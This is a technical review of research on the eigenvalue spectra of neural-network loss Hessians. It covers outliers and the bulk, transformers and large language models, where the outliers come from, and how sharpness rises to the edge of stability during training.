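Yao, Gholami and colleagues used *PyHessian* to examine ResNets with 20, 32, 38 and 56 layers on CIFAR-10. They removed either batch normalisation or the residual connections, and tuned the learning rate for each network. The table gives each network's accuracy.

| Layers | Standard ResNet | Without batch normalisation | Without residual connections |
|---|---|---|---|
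| 20 | 92.0% | 87.3% | 90.7% |
| 32 | 92.1% | 66.6% | 89.8% |
| 38 | 92.4% | 53.7% | 88.9% |
| 56 | 93.6% | could not train | 87.4% |

Removing batch normalisation from a 20-layer network made the minimum flatter, reducing the largest eigenvalue from 150 to 100. In a 32-layer network, removing it made the minimum sharper, and the trace (the sum of all the eigenvalues) rose from 2,000 to 10,000. Yao and colleagues concluded that batch normalisation smooths the loss only in deeper networks, contrary to a common belief.

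The result for 20 layers does not contradict Ghorbani and colleagues, because their claim was about the ratio of the outliers to the rest of the spectrum. Eigenvalues of 100 and 150 are absolute sizes, which depend on the scale of the weights. The results for 32 and 38 layers are hard to interpret because those networks trained so badly without batch normalisation that their spectra were measured at points of high loss, not good minima.

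The two groups disagree about the effect of removing residual connections. Ghorbani and colleagues found that it moved all the eigenvalues of ResNet-32 substantially towards zero, while Yao and colleagues found that it slightly increased the largest eigenvalue, the trace and the range of the spectrum at every depth. Ghorbani and colleagues measured their networks after 40,000 steps, just as the learning rate was due to drop for the first time, whereas Yao and colleagues followed theirs to the end of training. This difference in timing may explain the disagreement, but neither group tested that.

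Batch normalisation is better described as shrinking the outliers than as removing them. Papyan replaced the dropout layers in VGG11 with batch normalisation, and his networks still had clear outliers. He did not compare them with networks that lacked batch normalisation, so the outliers might have been larger without it.

### Transformers

Language models use a different architecture, the transformer. In *Why Transformers Need Adam*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) investigated why stochastic gradient descent trains transformers much worse than Adam does, although it works as well as Adam on convolutional image networks. They estimated the full spectra of the language model GPT-2 (125 million weights) on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and of the image transformer ViT-base (86 million) on ImageNet. They compared these spectra with those of two convolutional networks, VGG16 (138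 million) and ResNet-18.

The spectra were largely similar. In all of them, most negative eigenvalues disappeared during training, leaving a bulk and some outliers, and the transformers had no unusually large outliers. The bulk and outliers are therefore not limited to convolutional networks or to tasks with few classes. Zhang and colleagues divided each spectrum by its tenth-largest eigenvalue, so their plots compare shapes, not absolute curvature. Because the spectra were largely similar, the full spectrum could not explain the gap between the two training methods.

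Spectra computed separately for each block of weights, such as the embedding, attention and fully connected layers of the language model BERT, differed widely between blocks in the transformers tested but were similar in the convolutional networks. The comparison was made at the start of training, so it does not describe trained transformers.

The spectrum of the full Hessian can't be assembled from the spectra of its separate blocks. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* reports a test on the language model Qwen-0.6B, with its weights divided into 28 layers. The researchers multiplied random vectors by the full Hessian and by a version without the interactions between layers. The average cosine similarity between the two results was 0.31, where 1 means the same direction. Squaring this suggests that curvature within layers supplied only about a tenth of the full result. If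 all parts of the Hessian were equally strong, the share would be one in 28, or about four per cent. Curvature within a layer is thus somewhat stronger than curvature between layers, but most of the total lies between layers.

### Language models with billions of weights

The estimates for larger models depend heavily on the text used to compute the Hessian. The training data for most of these models is not public, so researchers compute the loss on a standard text collection instead. This gives the Hessian of a different loss from the one minimised in training.

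| Model | Weights | Text used for the Hessian | Trained on this text? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 125 million | OpenWebText | yes | bulk and outliers, few negative eigenvalues |
| Pythia | 160 million | the Pile | yes | bulk and isolated outliers |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | the Pile | yes | stable spectrum at two finite-difference distances |
| Qwen, distilled by DeepSeek | 1.5 billion | RealNews | unknown | gradual decay, with outliers |
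| Pythia | 12 billion | the Pile | yes | negative eigenvalues vanish with more text |
| Pythia | 12 billion | Wikipedia text | disputed | large negative eigenvalues remain |
| Llama, distilled by DeepSeek | 70 billion | Wikitext, RealNews | unknown | large outliers of both signs |
| OpenAI's open-weight model | 120 billion | Wikitext | unknown | very large negative eigenvalues |

The Pythia models are the most informative because their training data, the 800-gigabyte Pile, is public. In *HessFormer*, Granziol (2025) estimated the spectrum of the 12-billion-weight version from samples of different sizes. The spectrum had negative eigenvalues with a small sample of the Pile but none with a larger one. With Wikipedia text, a larger sample shrank all the eigenvalues, but large negative ones remained.

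A small sample can thus produce negative eigenvalues that are poor evidence about the full training loss. Averaging over fewer examples leaves more noise in the Hessian, which widens its spectrum in both directions. The Wikipedia result also suggests that negative eigenvalues persist on text the model has not learned. Granziol describes the model as not trained on that text, but the Pile contains English Wikipedia, so the contrast with training data is less clear than it seems.

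For the 70-billion-weight model, Granziol published the output of the estimate itself. It came from ten Lanczos steps and a single random start vector. Multiplying a node's share of the density by 70 billion gives the approximate number of eigenvalues it represents. These are the results for a quarter of the Wikitext data:

| Node | Share of the density | Share × 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| −82,222 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.6 |
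| −81,375 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.8 |
| −50,411 | 4.9 × 10⁻¹² | 0.3 |
| −36,873 | 4.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3.4 |
| −22,339 | 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.2 |
| −7,015 | 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 14 |
| 0.0145 | 1.0000 | nearly all |
| 4,249 | 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 26 |
| 11,932 | 2.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.4 |
| 21,408 | 8.0 × 10⁻¹² | 0.6 |

Taken at face value, the results have about 50 eigenvalues out of 70 billion far from zero, and the largest in absolute value are negative. The individual numbers are unreliable because they come from one start vector. The two nodes near −82,000 could be two neighbouring eigenvalues or one eigenvalue and its ghost (a spurious copy), since Granziol skipped reorthogonalisation. In his tests on a 1.5-billion-weight model, 25 steps without it already produced several ghosts.

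The position of the node that represents the bulk is also uncertain. It is 0.0145 here and 0.0000011 in a run on RealNews, a collection of news articles. Both look like zero on a plot, but 70 billion eigenvalues of 0.0145 would add up to about a billion, while the absolute values of all the outliers add up to roughly 630,000. Granziol expected another random start vector to give a value closer to the RealNews one. He left open whether the Hessian has exact zeros or only a great many nearly flat directions, because the calculation is not precise enough to distinguish them.

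He found the large negative outliers strange because they indicate directions in which the loss could fall steeply, which is unusual for a trained model. They persisted when he switched to the Pile and when he used more text, as far as his computing resources allowed. One explanation is that the model was never trained to a minimum on this text. DeepSeek had also retrained it to imitate a stronger model, which changes the loss it was trained on. Granziol and Juarev called their plot for the 120-billion-weight model "only indicative", and they used text sequences of only 64 tokens.

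The smaller models give cleaner spectra. For the Pythia model with 160 million weights, Granziol and Juarev used full reorthogonalisation and sequences of up to 2,048 tokens from the Pile. Using 30 times as much text did not meaningfully change the spectrum, but in the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, the number of outliers grew with the amount of news text. The outliers were absent when Granziol fed a trained model random data instead of real text, which agrees with the conjecture that outliers depend on the data.

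### A gap or a gradual decline

Some researchers found that the k-th largest eigenvalue is roughly proportional to a power of 1/k, a smoother pattern than the two separate groups suggested by "bulk and outliers". Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning*, fitted such a power law to about 6,000 of the largest eigenvalues of LeNet, a small image network. About ten outliers lay off the fitted line. They considered estimates of the eigenvalues near zero too inaccurate and thought they took too much computation. Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure*, reported the same kind of law in well-trained convolutional networks and language models, and called the two-part description rough.

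A power law can look like a bulk and outliers on an ordinary density plot. Suppose that a network has ten million weights and that its k-th largest eigenvalue is 100/k. The top ten eigenvalues then run from 100 to 10, while 99.99 per cent of the spectrum is below 0.1, a thousandth of the largest, even though no break separates outliers from a bulk. Plotting the eigenvalues against their rank on logarithmic axes would distinguish the two cases, because a power law gives a straight line and a separate group of outliers gives a break.

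The two descriptions are compatible for LeNet, where about ten outliers lie off a line that fits thousands of smaller eigenvalues. They are harder to compare in the largest models, because ten Lanczos nodes are too few to show whether thousands of eigenvalues follow such a line.

### What these studies did not measure

None of these studies reliably counted the outliers of a language model with billions of weights. A language model chooses each next token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, so there could be tens of thousands of outliers if each token acted as a class. Estimates with ten or twenty nodes cannot confirm or rule this out.

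For the models with 70 and 120 billion weights, the researchers did not have the loss that training had minimised or average over several start vectors. It is therefore unclear from their spectra whether the large negative eigenvalues come from the unfamiliar text, the small samples or the models themselves. Granziol noted in 2025 that the leading open models already had more than 700 billion weights, ten times as many as the largest he had measured.

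These studies include no equivalent of the batch-normalisation experiments for language models. Transformers usually use layer normalisation, which normalises each example separately, and none of the groups tested whether the outliers grew without it.

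## Where the outliers and the bulk come from

Papyan split the Hessian into parts and estimated the spectrum of each to find out what produces the outliers and the bulk. The outliers come from the Gauss-Newton term, where they reflect the division of the examples into classes. Most of the training Hessian's bulk comes from the residual term, which Sagun and colleagues had argued was negligible.

### The two terms measured separately

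In 2018, Papyan trained VGG11 on MNIST with 5,000 images per class and estimated the spectra of the Hessian, the Gauss-Newton term and the residual term. The Hessian's outliers appeared at about the same positions in the Gauss-Newton spectrum, while the residual spectrum had no outliers.

If the eigenvalues of the Gauss-Newton term and of the Hessian are each sorted from largest to smallest, adding the residual term shifts each eigenvalue by at most the residual term's largest absolute eigenvalue. An outlier much larger than this bound must therefore be close to the corresponding Gauss-Newton eigenvalue.

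The bulk had a different source from the outliers. On the training images, the residual term's bulk closely resembled the Hessian's, while the Gauss-Newton term's bulk was much narrower. On the test images, the two terms' bulks were closer in width, and the Gauss-Newton term supplied the upper edge of the Hessian's bulk.

Sagun and colleagues argued that the residual term could be ignored, assuming that the slopes ℓ′ are uncorrelated with the second derivatives of the outputs. Papyan found that the residual term was never negligible compared with the Gauss-Newton term and was sometimes larger. In VGG11 on CIFAR-10, the Gauss-Newton term shrank late in training until it was negligible.

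The 2017 argument still explains the outliers of many networks reasonably well, including that year's small MNIST networks, where the residual term was probably too small to shift the outliers much. But when a network has far more weights than examples, most of the Gauss-Newton term's other eigenvalues are tiny or exactly zero, so even a small residual term supplies nearly all the curvature in those directions.

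### The tail of the residual term

Papyan also examined the residual term's spectrum more closely, using test images and a VGG11 trained on 1,351 MNIST digits per class. It was almost perfectly symmetric about zero, and its density fell off roughly as a power of the eigenvalue's size:

density ∝ |λ|^−2.7

He fitted this law to part of the spectrum. He then estimated the density of the logarithm of the eigenvalues, which he considered more precise, and got an exponent of −2.2. Both fits were very close (R² = 0.99), but doubling the eigenvalue divides the density by 6.5 under the first law and by 4.6 under the second. The exponent is therefore uncertain, and both estimates come from one network on one dataset.

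The residual term's eigenvalue density has a power-law tail, which rules out the common simplifying assumption that it follows the semicircle law. That law usually describes large symmetric matrices with independent random entries, and its density drops to zero at a sharp edge.

The tail may be related to the power laws that other researchers fitted to the whole Hessian. If the density falls as |λ|^−a, the k-th largest eigenvalue is proportional to k^(−1/(a−1)), which gives exponents of about −0.6 and −0.8 for Papyan's two fits. *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* describes a law of this form and explains it with a maximum-entropy argument about the whole spectrum. The residual term supplies most of the training bulk, so it could produce part of that law. Testing this would require fitting the spectra of the residual term and the full Hessian in the same network.

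### Gradients under every possible label

The linear neuron of 1990 had an outlier because its inputs had a non-zero mean. In 2019, Papyan found a similar cause for the outliers of the Gauss-Newton term, which is an average of outer products of uncentered gradient vectors. These vectors fall into groups whose means are far from zero.

The vectors are not only the gradients used in training. Take a classifier with C classes and the cross-entropy loss, and an example to which it assigns the probabilities p₁, …, p_C. For each label k, let gₖ be the gradient that the example would have if its label were k. Training uses only the gradient for the true label, but the example's contribution to the Gauss-Newton term involves all C of them:

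Σₖ pₖ gₖ gₖᵀ

This identity is exact. Each possible label counts in proportion to the probability that the network assigns to it.

With two classes, let d be the gradient of the first output minus the gradient of the second, and suppose that the example belongs to class 1 and the network gives that class probability p = 0.9. The gradient is −0.1d under the true label and 0.9d under the wrong label. Weighted by its probability, the true label contributes 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 times ddᵀ, and the wrong label contributes 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.081 times ddᵀ. The sum is 0.09ddᵀ, where the coefficient is p(1 − p), as in the blob experiments, and nine tenths of this curvature comes from the wrong label.

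Papyan sorted these gradients by true class and by label, which gives C² groups. He set aside the C groups in which the label is the true class, because those gradients are close to zero at the end of training. For each true class, he averaged the means of the remaining C − 1 groups to get a class mean. This splits the Gauss-Newton term into a sum of four matrices. The table uses the version of this decomposition in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* and gives the largest possible number of nonzero eigenvalues for each matrix.

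| Part | Built from | Nonzero eigenvalues, at most | With ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | the class means | C | 10 |
| Cross-class | the differences between group means and their class mean | C(C − 2) | 80 |
| Within-group | the scatter of single examples around their group mean | depends on the number of examples | usually thousands |
| True-label | the group means under the true label | C | 10 |

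If the groups of one class lie close together and the classes lie far apart, the class part has C large eigenvalues and the cross-class part has many smaller ones. Papyan found this arrangement in VGG11, ResNet18 and DenseNet40 trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 10 to 5,000 training examples per class. The eigenvalues of the class part alone were close to the C largest eigenvalues of the whole term, but always slightly smaller, because the other three parts can only add curvature.

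This gives a way to estimate the outliers by averaging gradients, without running an eigenvalue algorithm on the Hessian. The evidence from ImageNet is weaker. Papyan drew two-dimensional maps of the group means for ten randomly chosen classes, and most of the means clustered by true class.

### Removing one part at a time

The split is useful only if each part accounts for a visible feature of the spectrum. Papyan tested this by subtracting one part at a time from the Gauss-Newton term and estimating the spectrum again. He used VGG11, trained on 136 CIFAR-10 images per class. With 1,360 images and ten classes, at most 12,240 of the term's 28 million eigenvalues can be nonzero. He plotted the logarithms of the eigenvalues because some features are too small to see otherwise.

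The full term had a main bulk, a small group of larger eigenvalues to its right and another small group to its left. The subtractions had these effects:

- Without the class part, the outliers on the right disappeared.
- Without the cross-class part, the small group on the left disappeared.
- Without the within-group part, the main bulk disappeared.
- Without the true-label part, nothing clearly changed.

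Papyan built the class part from averages over classes, so the first result links the outliers to the class labels. The result would mean little if he had built the class part from the matrix's own top eigenvectors, because subtracting those always removes the outliers.

*Traces* calls the cross-class eigenvalues a mini-bulk. Its diagram of a typical spectrum puts them between the main bulk and the outliers, but in this VGG11 they were smaller than the eigenvalues in the main bulk. The number of eigenvalues in each group is thus more predictable than the order of the groups. The main bulk here comes from the Gauss-Newton term alone, and in the full training Hessian the residual term largely obscures it.

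All these experiments used cross-entropy and classes of equal size. They don't explain why the groups have large means or show what happens when some classes are much more common than others.

### Why the gradients cluster

Fort and Ganguli (2019), in *Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes*, traced the clusters to the network's outputs. A classifier has one output, or logit, per class, and each logit has its own gradient with respect to the weights. Fort and Ganguli measured the cosine similarity between these gradients for pairs of examples. Gradients of the same logit pointed in similar directions, even for examples from different classes, and were slightly more similar for examples of that logit's own class. Gradients of different logits were nearly perpendicular. This held for fully connected and convolutional networks, with ReLU and tanh activations, before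 and after training.

Three classes are enough to show how this produces outliers. Suppose that the gradient of output k is the same vector aₖ for every example, that a₁, a₂ and a₃ are perpendicular and equally long, and that the network is confident and correct. An example of class 1 then has the gradient a₁ − a₂ under label 2 and a₁ − a₃ under label 3, so the mean for class 1 is

a₁ − (a₂ + a₃)/2

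The means for the other two classes have the same form. The three means add up to zero, so they span only two dimensions, and the Gauss-Newton term has two outliers. The differences between groups, such as (a₃ − a₂)/2, lie in the same plane, so there is no mini-bulk. A separate mini-bulk can appear only if an output's gradient also depends on the true class of the example. The slightly higher similarity within classes is a sign of this dependence.

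Fort and Ganguli then built a random model with ten classes, 300 examples and 1,000 weights. Each logit's gradient on an example was the sum of a random vector shared by all examples and noise specific to that example. They set the noise level so that the gradients were as similar across examples as those measured in real networks. The model's Hessian had a bulk and nine outliers. The model used no images or trained weights, so clustered logit gradients are enough to produce outliers in a classifier.

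The cluster experiments of 2017 left open whether the number of outliers depends on the number of clusters in the data or the number of network outputs, since adding clusters also added outputs. In the random model, the number of outliers follows the number of outputs. The model leaves out the residual term, so its bulk comes entirely from noise in the logit gradients. It explains the outliers better than the bulk that Papyan measured on training data.

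### One layer at a time

*Dissecting Hessian* explains the outliers through each layer's inputs. In a fully connected ReLU network, the Hessian for one layer's weights and one example is a Kronecker product, M ⊗ xxᵀ, where x is the layer's input and M contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The eigenvalues of a Kronecker product are the pairwise products of its factors' eigenvalues.

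Wu, Zhu and colleagues conjectured that the average of the product of M and xxᵀ over many examples is close to the product of their averages. The average of xxᵀ usually has one dominant eigenvalue, because the inputs to most layers are ReLU outputs, which are never negative and so have a large mean. The same effect produced the outlier in the 1990 linear neuron. If so, the layer's largest Hessian eigenvalues are approximately the eigenvalues of the average M multiplied by this dominant eigenvalue.

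They also proved that the average M has rank approximately C − 1 in a wide two-layer network with random inputs and random weights. Like Fort and Ganguli's random model, this result requires neither training nor class structure in the inputs.

The product also explains two other observations by Wu, Zhu and colleagues. When they rearranged each of a layer's top eigenvectors into the shape of its weight matrix, the result was close to rank one, meaning nearly the product of one input direction and one output direction. When they trained the same network twice from different random weights, the two sets of top eigenvectors spanned very similar spaces, although the weights were nearly perpendicular. With batch normalisation, the average of xxᵀ was much further from rank one, and the layer's Hessian often lost this structure. This fits Ghorbani and colleagues' finding that batch normalisation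 shrinks the outliers.

The conjecture worked reasonably well for the top eigenvalues of a network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons. *Traces* compared the same kind of product with the Gauss-Newton term, layer by layer, in an eight-layer network with 2,048 neurons per layer, and the product's outliers and mini-bulks were clearly in the wrong places. When Papyan formed the product separately for each class and averaged the results, the match improved greatly, especially in the deeper layers. Averaging over all classes at once loses the link between a layer's input and the error signal, because both depend on the class.

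### C outliers or C − 1

The three-class example gives C − 1 outliers, but Papyan's class part can have C. Whether the extra outlier appears depends on how much an output's gradient varies with the true class.

In the two-class model, suppose the averages of d over the examples of each class have equal lengths and cosine similarity ρ. If the network gives every example's true class the same probability, these class means produce two eigenvalues in the ratio (1 + ρ) to (1 − ρ). If the gradients depend only on the output, then ρ = 1 and there is one outlier. At ρ = 0.8 the second eigenvalue is a ninth of the first, and at ρ = 0 there are two equal outliers. Fort and Ganguli's measurements suggest that ρ is well above zero, which would give C − 1 large outliers and a smaller one that may or may not be separate from the bulk.

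Fort and Ganguli also wrote that their model produces C outliers if the shared gradients have different lengths, but they did not show this result, and their formula makes it doubtful. Raising all the outputs by the same amount leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so the shared gradients can produce at most C − 1 outliers, whatever their lengths. Any further outlier would have to come from the noise. This limit applies to cross-entropy but not to squared error, where raising all the outputs changes the loss.

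*Hessian Surgery* links the overall mean of the gradients to the smallest of the C outliers, while the schematic picture in *Traces* links it to the largest. *Traces* demonstrates its link for the activations and error signals of single layers, so the two papers may be describing different matrices.

Measurements have not settled the matter. The count of eight clear outliers and a borderline ninth for a ResNet-50 comes from a single run of ten Lanczos steps, with 128 images per Hessian-vector product. That run also returned an eigenvalue of −1.1, which the researchers attributed to noise. A positive outlier of similar magnitude would be indistinguishable from noise, even though it would be far above the bulk.

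The number of outliers can also exceed C. *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape* (2024) reports six outliers for the language model RoBERTa, fine-tuned to sort pairs of sentences into three classes, even though the model uses layer normalisation. Six is the number of ways to pair a true class with a wrong label. The class part and the cross-class part can each supply up to three outliers, so together they could explain all six. A subtraction test like Papyan's would show whether they do.

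Large eigenvalues can also separate without any classes, as in Arjevani's regression network and the linear networks of Deng and colleagues.

### Next-token prediction with unequal classes

Each token in a language model's vocabulary is a class. *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives vocabulary sizes of 32,000 for Llama 2 and 128,000 for DeepSeek-V3. Even with one outlier for each of 128,000 tokens, outliers would make up only about a millionth of the spectrum of a model with 120 billion weights.

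The classes also differ greatly in size. By Zipf's law, the k-th most frequent word in a text has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k. With 50,000 tokens, the most frequent would make up about 9 per cent of the text, the tenth 0.9 per cent and the thousandth 0.009 per cent. Papyan's experiments used classes of equal size, so they don't cover this case.

Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, worked out what unequal classes do to the Hessian of a softmax classifier with one layer. Each class k has its own row of weights, and the block of the Hessian for that row is approximately

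p(1 − p) πₖ Hₖ

where πₖ is the frequency of the class, p is the probability that the model gives to the correct class and Hₖ is the average of xxᵀ over the examples of the class. The formula assumes that the model gives the correct class the same probability p on every example and gives the other classes only about the probability they would have by chance. Before training, all the blocks are the same size. As the model learns, they come to differ in proportion to the class frequencies.

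In their experiment on a linear model, the off-diagonal blocks, which link different classes, were orders of magnitude smaller than the diagonal ones. Dong and colleagues proved a related result for random weights. With C classes, the ratio of off-diagonal to diagonal blocks shrinks as 1/C in a linear classifier and as 1/√C in the hidden layer of a two-layer network. They stress that the block structure of a matrix does not determine its eigenvalues.

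Still, if the linking blocks are negligible, the eigenvalues of the output layer are approximately those of the class blocks Hₖ. Each Hₖ should have one large eigenvalue, because the inputs of a class usually have a non-zero mean. The output layer would then have one large eigenvalue per token, proportional to the token's frequency. The thousandth largest would be about a thousandth the size of the largest. The spectrum would have a few very large outliers and then decline gradually into the bulk, with no gap after the first K eigenvalues, where K is the number of classes.

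This prediction covers only the output layer and assumes equal probabilities p and similar inputs for all tokens. It agrees with the power laws that Tang and colleagues fitted to the Hessians of language models, although such a law could have other causes.

*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) provides indirect evidence from a related matrix, which measures how strongly small changes in a model's activations affect its next-token probabilities for a given text. The matrix's eigenvalues fell roughly as 1/rank between ranks 2 and 80, in models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. Their rate of decline closely followed that of the model's token probabilities, after the probabilities were adjusted for the distances between the tokens' output weights. A matrix of this kind appears in the Gauss-Newton term for a single prediction,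 but the Hessian averages over many texts and involves all the weights, so its spectrum could fall at a different rate.

The measured spectra of the largest models are too coarse to test the prediction properly. In Granziol's estimate for a 70-billion-weight model, only about 50 eigenvalues were far from zero. This is evidence against tens of thousands of outliers as large as the top ones, but the node that represents the bulk could include smaller ones. A smaller experiment would be more informative. To compare training methods, Kunstner and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on a version of ImageNet in which the class frequencies fall as 1/k. Estimating the top Hessian eigenvalues of that network and of one trained on equally frequent classes would show directly whether the outliers follow the class frequencies.

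Papyan found that the residual term has no outliers, but this may not extend to these models either. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* estimates very large negative eigenvalues, which can only come from that term.

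## How the spectrum changes during training

Measurements during training show that the large negative eigenvalues disappear within the first few hundred steps. The largest eigenvalue then tends to rise until it reaches the limit set by the step size. Meanwhile, most of the gradient comes to lie along the outlier directions, although moving along those directions does little to lower the loss.

### The loss of negative eigenvalues

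Ghorbani and colleagues tracked the spectrum of ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10. Large negative eigenvalues dominated the spectrum at initialization. By step 400, less than one per cent of the way through training, they had disappeared and the overall shape had settled. This may have happened even sooner, since the researchers did not look for the earliest point. They saw the same thing on ImageNet. Sagun and colleagues had previously found that small networks lacked large negative eigenvalues after training.

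In the two-weight model f = ab, negative curvature can vanish long before the model fits its data. When training begins at a = b = 0.1 with a step size of 0.1, the eigenvalue along (1, 1) starts at −0.97 and turns positive after 21 steps, when the loss is still 40 per cent of its starting value. In a real network, the residual term, which is the source of all negative eigenvalues, also tends to shrink as the fit improves.

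Small negative eigenvalues remain. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites *Negative eigenvalues of the Hessian in deep neural networks* (Alain, Le Roux and Manzagol, 2019) as early evidence of this. On small datasets, the negative eigenvalues were much smaller in absolute value than the largest positive one. Cai and colleagues tested whether this also holds for language models with 43 to 787 million weights, using over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 training runs. They trained the models with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Because Adam uses a different step size for each weight, they rescaled the Hessian accordingly before measuring it.

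The smallest eigenvalue was negative at many of these checkpoints, whatever the batch size or learning-rate schedule. After the warm-up phase had raised the step size to its full value, the smallest eigenvalue's absolute value was at most a tenth of the largest positive eigenvalue.

Measuring the smallest eigenvalue correctly requires averaging the Hessian over many batches. On average, the smallest eigenvalue of a single batch's Hessian is never above that of the full Hessian, and it is often well below. Suppose one batch gives a diagonal Hessian with entries 3 and −1, and another gives one with entries −1 and 3. Each has a smallest eigenvalue of −1, but both eigenvalues of their average are 1. Cai and colleagues avoided this bias by using a version of power iteration that takes a new batch for each multiplication.

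Even small negative eigenvalues limit how long a quadratic approximation of the loss stays useful. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ = −0.1, a step size of 0.01 multiplies the distance from the critical point by 1.001 each step, so the distance doubles in about 700 steps. A smaller step size only delays the growth. Cai and colleagues found that training on the quadratic approximation diverged in this way while training on the actual loss remained stable. They named this the "edge of convexity".

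### Sharpness rises to the stability limit

Once the early negative curvature has gone, the largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, usually grows. Cohen and colleagues studied this growth in 2021 with full-batch gradient descent and named it progressive sharpening. One of their networks had two hidden layers of 200 tanh neurons and learned to classify 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With a very small step size, its sharpness dipped briefly and then rose for the rest of training.

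With a step size of 0.01, gradient descent on a quadratic loss is stable only up to a sharpness of 2 / 0.01 = 200. The sharpness rose to 200, and the weights began to oscillate along the top eigenvector with growing amplitude, as the quadratic approximation predicts. About 215 steps later, the oscillations were large enough to make the loss jump. Training on a quadratic would have diverged, but here the loss kept falling, with frequent short rises, while the sharpness stayed at or just above 200. Cohen and colleagues called this regime the edge of stability.

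"Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability" (Cohen et al., 2021) reports that, during full-batch gradient descent, the largest Hessian eigenvalue tends to rise until it reaches about 2 / step size, then stays near that value. This rise, called progressive sharpening, occurred in fully connected and convolutional networks, with and without batch normalisation, and in a transformer trained on Wikipedia text. The next few eigenvalues also rose until they levelled off near 2 / step size. Progressive sharpening was weaker in wide networks, in shallow ones and on easy tasks.

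The sharpness grew from 6.3 to 2,227.6 in a VGG network with batch normalisation, trained on all of CIFAR-10 with almost infinitely small steps. Staying below the limit for the whole run would require a step size under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, for which the limit is only 12.5, the same network finished training in 329 steps.

This result weakens the advice from the 1990s to set the step size to 1 / sharpness. Cohen and colleagues found that recomputing this step size throughout training worked much worse than keeping the initial value. The recomputed step size shrank as the sharpness rose, which slowed training.

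Momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous update to each new one, changes the limit. For standard (Polyak) momentum, the limit becomes (2 + 2β) / step size, which is 380 for β = 0.9 and a step size of 0.01. For Nesterov momentum, it is about 136 with the same settings. In both cases, the sharpness rose to the new limit and levelled off there.

With the cross-entropy loss, the sharpness usually drops at the end of training because confident predictions shrink the Gauss-Newton term. The derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights keep growing during this phase, so the drop comes from the loss function.

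The cause of progressive sharpening is less clear. *Training on the Edge of Stability Is Caused by Layerwise Jacobian Alignment* (2024) notes that the rise in sharpness comes mainly from the Gauss-Newton term, and attributes it to growing alignment between the layers' Jacobians (the matrices of derivatives of each layer's output with respect to its input). Cohen, Damian and colleagues still describe progressive sharpening as theoretically unexplained in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024).

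### Why training stays stable at the edge

Explaining why training does not diverge at the edge of stability requires third derivatives of the loss, which describe how the curvature changes from point to point. A quadratic approximation cannot explain it because its curvature is the same everywhere. Damian, Nichani and Lee gave an explanation for one oscillating direction, and Cohen, Damian and colleagues extended it to several.

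A loss with two variables shows the mechanism:

L(x, y) = ½ y x²

For positive y, the loss ½yx² has a valley along the line x = 0, and y is the curvature across it. The derivative with respect to y is ½x², which is zero at the bottom of the valley and positive on both sides. Gradient descent therefore leaves y unchanged at the bottom and reduces it everywhere else, so oscillating across the valley moves the weights to where the valley is wider.

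With a step size of 0.01, the limit is 200. From x = 10 and y = 202, the first step moves x to −10.2 and y to 201.5. After four steps, y is 199.9, below the limit, and the oscillation starts to shrink. In a neural network, progressive sharpening then pushes the sharpness up again and the cycle repeats.

In the general case, let the weights oscillate around a point w̄ along the top eigenvector u, with displacement x. If λ₁(w) is the sharpness at w, the gradient at the displaced point is approximately

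∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xλ₁u + ½x²∇λ₁

The second term drives the oscillation and averages to zero over time, because x is positive about as often as it is negative. Because x² is never negative, the third term accumulates and has the same effect as taking small gradient descent steps on the sharpness.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues used this to describe the average path of the weights by a differential equation, which they call a central flow:

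dw/dt = −s [∇L + ½σ²∇λ₁]

Here s is the step size and σ² is the average of x². They chose the only value of σ² that keeps the sharpness exactly at 2/s, which is

σ² = 2 ⟨∇λ₁, −∇L⟩ / ‖∇λ₁‖²

The numerator measures how quickly ordinary gradient descent would raise the sharpness. The faster the sharpness would rise, the larger the oscillations must be to hold it in place.

In a test of the central flow on a vision transformer, trained on part of CIFAR-10 with squared error and a step size of 0.01, the sharpness reached 200 around step 2,900, and a second eigenvalue reached the same value around step 3,600. From then on, the weights oscillated along both eigenvectors. The central flow stayed close to the actual weights throughout, and its σ² matched the measured size of the oscillations. Gradient flow, the usual continuous approximation, ignores oscillations and moved steadily away from the actual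 weights.

This is strong evidence for the mechanism, because the equation predicts the path of the weights as well as the value at which the sharpness levels off. But the derivation is informal and covers only full-batch training.

According to *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026), the extra term affects groups of training examples differently, depending on how closely a group's gradient aligns with the gradient of the sharpness and how long the group's gradient stays large.

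### Small batches and adaptive methods

When training uses small batches, as it usually does in practice, the sharpness does not settle at 2 / step size. Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that it often did not settle at any fixed value. Larger steps and smaller batches still lead to lower sharpness.

In *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024), Andreyev and Beneventano proposed a different quantity for this case, which they call "batch sharpness". It is the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient, averaged over batches, and it hovers around 2 / step size. Most of their experiments trained ResNets on small images with plain stochastic gradient descent.

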